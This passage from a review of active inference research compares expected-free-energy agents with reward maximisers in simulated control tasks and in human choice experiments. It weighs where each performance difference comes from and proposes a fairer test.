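The form of the model also matters. Kandemir and Çelikok show that the entropy of the predicted next state consists of novelty plus the randomness of the environment. The standard agent they analyse adds a separate novelty term, so it counts novelty twice and also rewards pure randomness. The learned model of Nuijten and de Vries assumes the same amount of noise in every state, so randomness cannot attract the agent to one place over another. But this model cannot represent collisions, so no method succeeded in any of six runs with walls close to the cart. Steps that involved a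 wall made up 18% of the data but 62% of the error in the cart's predicted speed.

### A bonus with the wrong sign

Champion, Grześ and colleagues got the opposite result in *Deconstructing deep active inference*. Adding an information term to an agent that worked well made it perform badly.

The agents see an image of a shape and can move it up, down, left or right. Squares belong in the bottom left corner, and ellipses and hearts in the bottom right. When the shape crosses the bottom edge, the agent receives a reward that rises towards the correct corner and is negative near the wrong one. If the shape has not crossed after 50 moves, the agent receives a reward of −1. Both agents use neural networks to infer a hidden state from the image, predict how it will change, and estimate the long-term value of each action. They differ only in the information term.

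The reward-only agent, which also took some random actions to explore, solved the task and outperformed three standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The other agent chose "down" almost every time. This earns nothing on average, because shapes appear equally often on the left and right. Always choosing any other direction would lose 1.

The fault lies in how the agent approximates information gain. In the exact formula, information gain lowers G. The usual approximation in deep active inference uses a single belief in place of the different beliefs that different observations would produce. This turns the information gain term into a KL divergence from the predicted belief to the one the agent forms afterwards, which raises G. An agent that minimises this version of G therefore avoids having to revise its beliefs. For the two boiler gauges, the approximate term would penalise the good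 gauge by 0.51 nats and the broken one by nothing. In the image task, an agent that always chooses "down" becomes very good at predicting what comes next, which keeps the penalty low.

Champion and colleagues also multiplied the reward by a coefficient, which acts as the preference strength β. These are the scores of a version with a larger network for estimating values:

| Reward coefficient | Reward only | With the approximate information term |
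|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

As in the limit theorem, strong preferences make the two agents behave alike, here because they outweigh a faulty term. With preferences of ordinary strength, the fault is severe. When the researchers trained an agent on reward alone and then introduced just 1% of the term, the agent's reward dropped sharply.

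The collapse is strong evidence against this approximation, which many other deep agents use, but the exact G would not penalise the good gauge. Champion and colleagues do not settle how a deep agent should calculate information gain. The model of Nuijten and de Vries offers one way to calculate it, but represents uncertainty in only the last layer of each network.

Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Active Inference*, judge that active inference has not yet brought major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning methods. They report substantial gains from their new method, but these are not evidence that the information term helps, because the method does not use it. In their derivation, fixing the preferred observations makes the hidden states independent of them, so the information gain drops out. Their agent maximises its expected log preference plus a reward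 for varied actions.

### Two sources of food

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared their agent, which settled beside one of two food sources, with two others. One maximised empowerment, and the other followed the maximum occupancy principle, which means keeping future actions and states as varied as possible. They did not compare their agent with a reward maximiser.

Whether the active inference agent stays at one source depends on a parameter, d, that multiplies G before the agent turns it into action probabilities. At d = 0.5, the agent usually visited both sources and survived for 539 steps on average. At d = 2.5, it reached the second source in only 5% of episodes. At d = 10, it spent 99.8% of its time at a single source and survived for 4,883 steps. The maximum occupancy agent moved around more than the active inference agent did at any of these settings. When d was 0.8, the two agents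 survived for about the same time, but the maximum occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the sources per thousand steps and the active inference agent made 3.8.

A reward maximiser would also have good reason to stay at an empty food source. The active inference agent has no preference about where it is as long as it survives, so the matching reward maximiser would be rewarded only for survival. In the simpler version of the task, an empty source refills with probability 0.2 at each step, so an agent that waits for eight steps will find food with probability 0.83. Walking to the other source takes eight steps too, and if the agent has not checked it for a long time, the probability of food on arrival is 0.5. The ambiguity term also favours staying, but we cannot tell how much it adds without a reward-only version of the agent.

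The agent's survival also depends on the size of the penalty for death. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave running out of energy a preference probability of one in a million, which gives a total penalty of 1,382 nats for staying dead. They used a penalty of 100 in the simulations because at 1,382 the agent lived longer but hardly explored. When they set the penalty to zero, agents with d below about 2.5 assigned a higher value to being nearly starved than to being well fed.

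### Do people prefer more varied lotteries?

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, tested the entropy term on 20 students in Salzburg who had not eaten for at least three and a half hours. Each rated 18 snacks, and the experiment used the six in the middle of the ranking. The students then made 300 choices between two lotteries, each offering one to four different snacks with equal probability. At the end they received a snack from one of the lotteries they had chosen.

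Nothing in this task is hidden, so G differs from expected utility only in its reward for entropy, which is zero for one snack and 1.39 nats for four. If the lotteries have the same average utility, an expected utility maximiser is indifferent between them, but an active inference agent prefers the one with more snacks.

Most people preferred more snacks. In a regression that also included expected utility and the variance of the utilities, entropy had a positive effect for 16 of the 20 students, and the effect was significant for 14 of them. In trials where active inference predicted a clear preference and expected utility did not, people chose as active inference predicted 75% of the time.

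They then fitted two models to each person's choices, one with the entropy term and one without. Both models also estimated how much the person liked each snack and how consistently they chose. The scores below improve with a better fit and worsen with extra parameters, and a score closer to zero is better.

| Consistency of choice | With entropy | Expected utility only | People better described with entropy |
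|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated for each person | −4,680 | −4,957 | 15 of 20 |
| Same for everyone | −5,171 | −5,167 | 12 of 20 |

In the first row, the model with entropy leads by 276 points, 182 of them from one participant. In the second row, the lead disappears. Schwartenbeck and colleagues based their conclusion on a method less sensitive to outliers, which strongly favoured the model with entropy and individual consistency. The result is reasonable evidence that most of these people liked variety, but weak evidence about how much the entropy term improves predictions in general.

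Three students significantly avoided variety. No value of the preference strength β can explain their behaviour, because changing β alters how much weight entropy gets but never turns it into a penalty.

The design also cannot separate the effect of entropy from that of the number of snacks on offer, so people may simply like longer menus. The same problem applies to a follow-up in which 19 people chose between sets of colours, with nothing to win, and again preferred larger sets. An experiment could separate the two effects by offering the same two snacks with different probabilities, since a 50-50 lottery has an entropy of 0.69 nats and a 95-5 lottery has 0.20.

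Schwartenbeck and colleagues interpret the preference as "keeping options open", as Kuhn does, but here too chance determines which snack people get. The snacks were also deliberately similar in appeal. A harder test of G would be to see whether people give up a favourite snack for a gamble between that snack and a worse one.

*The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* reports a similar comparison with 24 people. The model with entropy explained more of the variation in choices for 21 of them, but the difference was small (R² of 0.81 compared with 0.78).

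### Do people pay for information?

In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 25 people doing a task much like the T-maze. One path always yielded 6 apples. The other yielded between 0 and 12, with an average of 9.6 in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one. The context changed at random from trial to trial. On some trials, people could give a ranger one apple to learn the context.

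Participants nearly always paid to learn the context. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that active inference captures people's urge to explore, and their active inference model described the choices better than two basic reinforcement learning models. But paying also increases the average number of apples earned. Either path yields 6 apples on average for someone who doesn't know the context. Knowing it lets them take the risky path in the good context and the safe one in the bad context, for an average of 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after paying. A reward maximiser who plans ahead would therefore also pay, once it knew the averages.

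The active inference model also had separate weights for reward, information about the context and information about the payoffs, fitted to each person. In G these weights are equal. A good fit therefore supports the idea that people value information, but not the equal weighting in G.

People's choices between a safe and a risky path are hard to reconcile with the snack experiment. When people did not know the context, both paths averaged 6 apples, but only the risky path's outcome was uncertain, with an entropy of 1.52 nats. An agent that valued entropy as in the snack model would prefer the risky path, but participants chose the two about equally often. Some aversion to risk might have cancelled out a taste for variety, or that taste might not extend to amounts of a single good.

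In *Active inference and the two-step task*, Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022) reanalysed four datasets from the two-step task, which is widely used in psychology. A person chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to a different second stage. There they choose again and either win or lose. The chances of winning drift over time, so rechecking an option can be useful.

Active inference clearly described the choices better than reinforcement learning in the two smallest datasets, with 24 and 21 people. In the other two, with 197 and 36, which model did better depended on how heavily the comparison penalised extra parameters. The reinforcement learning model combines habit and planning. It keeps only a single estimate of each option's value, whereas the active inference model keeps a probability distribution and gradually forgets options that the person has not tried. To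 evaluate the first choice, the reinforcement learning model counts only the best action at the second stage, while the active inference model adds up the scores of both actions.

Gijsen and colleagues acknowledge that these differences prevent a direct test of the objective. Their simulations suggest that the learning rule accounts for part of the better fit. The advantage of active inference was larger among people who planned more, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.63 in the two small datasets. It was less strongly related to how much people valued information.

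The fitted preference strengths allow a more direct comparison within the active inference model, because a person with very strong preferences behaves almost like a reward maximiser. About half of the participants had preferences weak enough for information to affect their choices. But the estimates were noisy, and even the people who seemed most interested in information switched between options more systematically than the model did.

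Part of the trouble is that people in such tasks mostly learn about an option by choosing it for its reward. Gijsen and colleagues point to an experiment by Horvath and colleagues that avoided this by withholding reward information on some trials. That experiment did find that people respond to a bonus calculated as an expected KL divergence. This supports including an information term in models of human choice, but a belief-dependent utility could also provide one.

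### Which differences come from the objective?

The table sets out what each reward-seeking rival could do and the likeliest source of the difference.

| Comparison | Reward-seeking rival | Likely source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tschantz and colleagues, mountain car | Planned ahead with a learned model; saw its state | Information term, with a planner that ignores future learning |
| Nuijten and de Vries, three sparse tasks | Planned 40 steps ahead; held beliefs about hidden states | The same |
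| Champion and colleagues, moving shapes | Estimated long-term value; inferred hidden states | Faulty approximation of information gain |
| Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, two food sources | None | Unknown; a survival maximiser might also stay |
| Schwartenbeck and colleagues, snacks | Nothing to plan and nothing hidden | Entropy term or a liking for longer menus |
| Zhang and colleagues, paid cue | Basic reinforcement learning, with and without a model | Unclear; a planner would buy the cue for its reward |
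| Gijsen and colleagues, two-step task | Planned two steps; kept single estimates | Learning rule, planning and objective together |

None of the simulations includes a reward maximiser that plans for what it will learn about its environment. Such a planner would also have reason to explore the pendulum or the mountain car, and comparing it with the full agent would show whether curiosity does more than compensate for planning that ignores future learning. The comparison is feasible in a maze of a few squares with unknown rules of movement, where the exact Bayes-optimal policy can be computed. The experimenter could also deduct reward for each exploratory step, so that the agent would have to give up reward to gain information.
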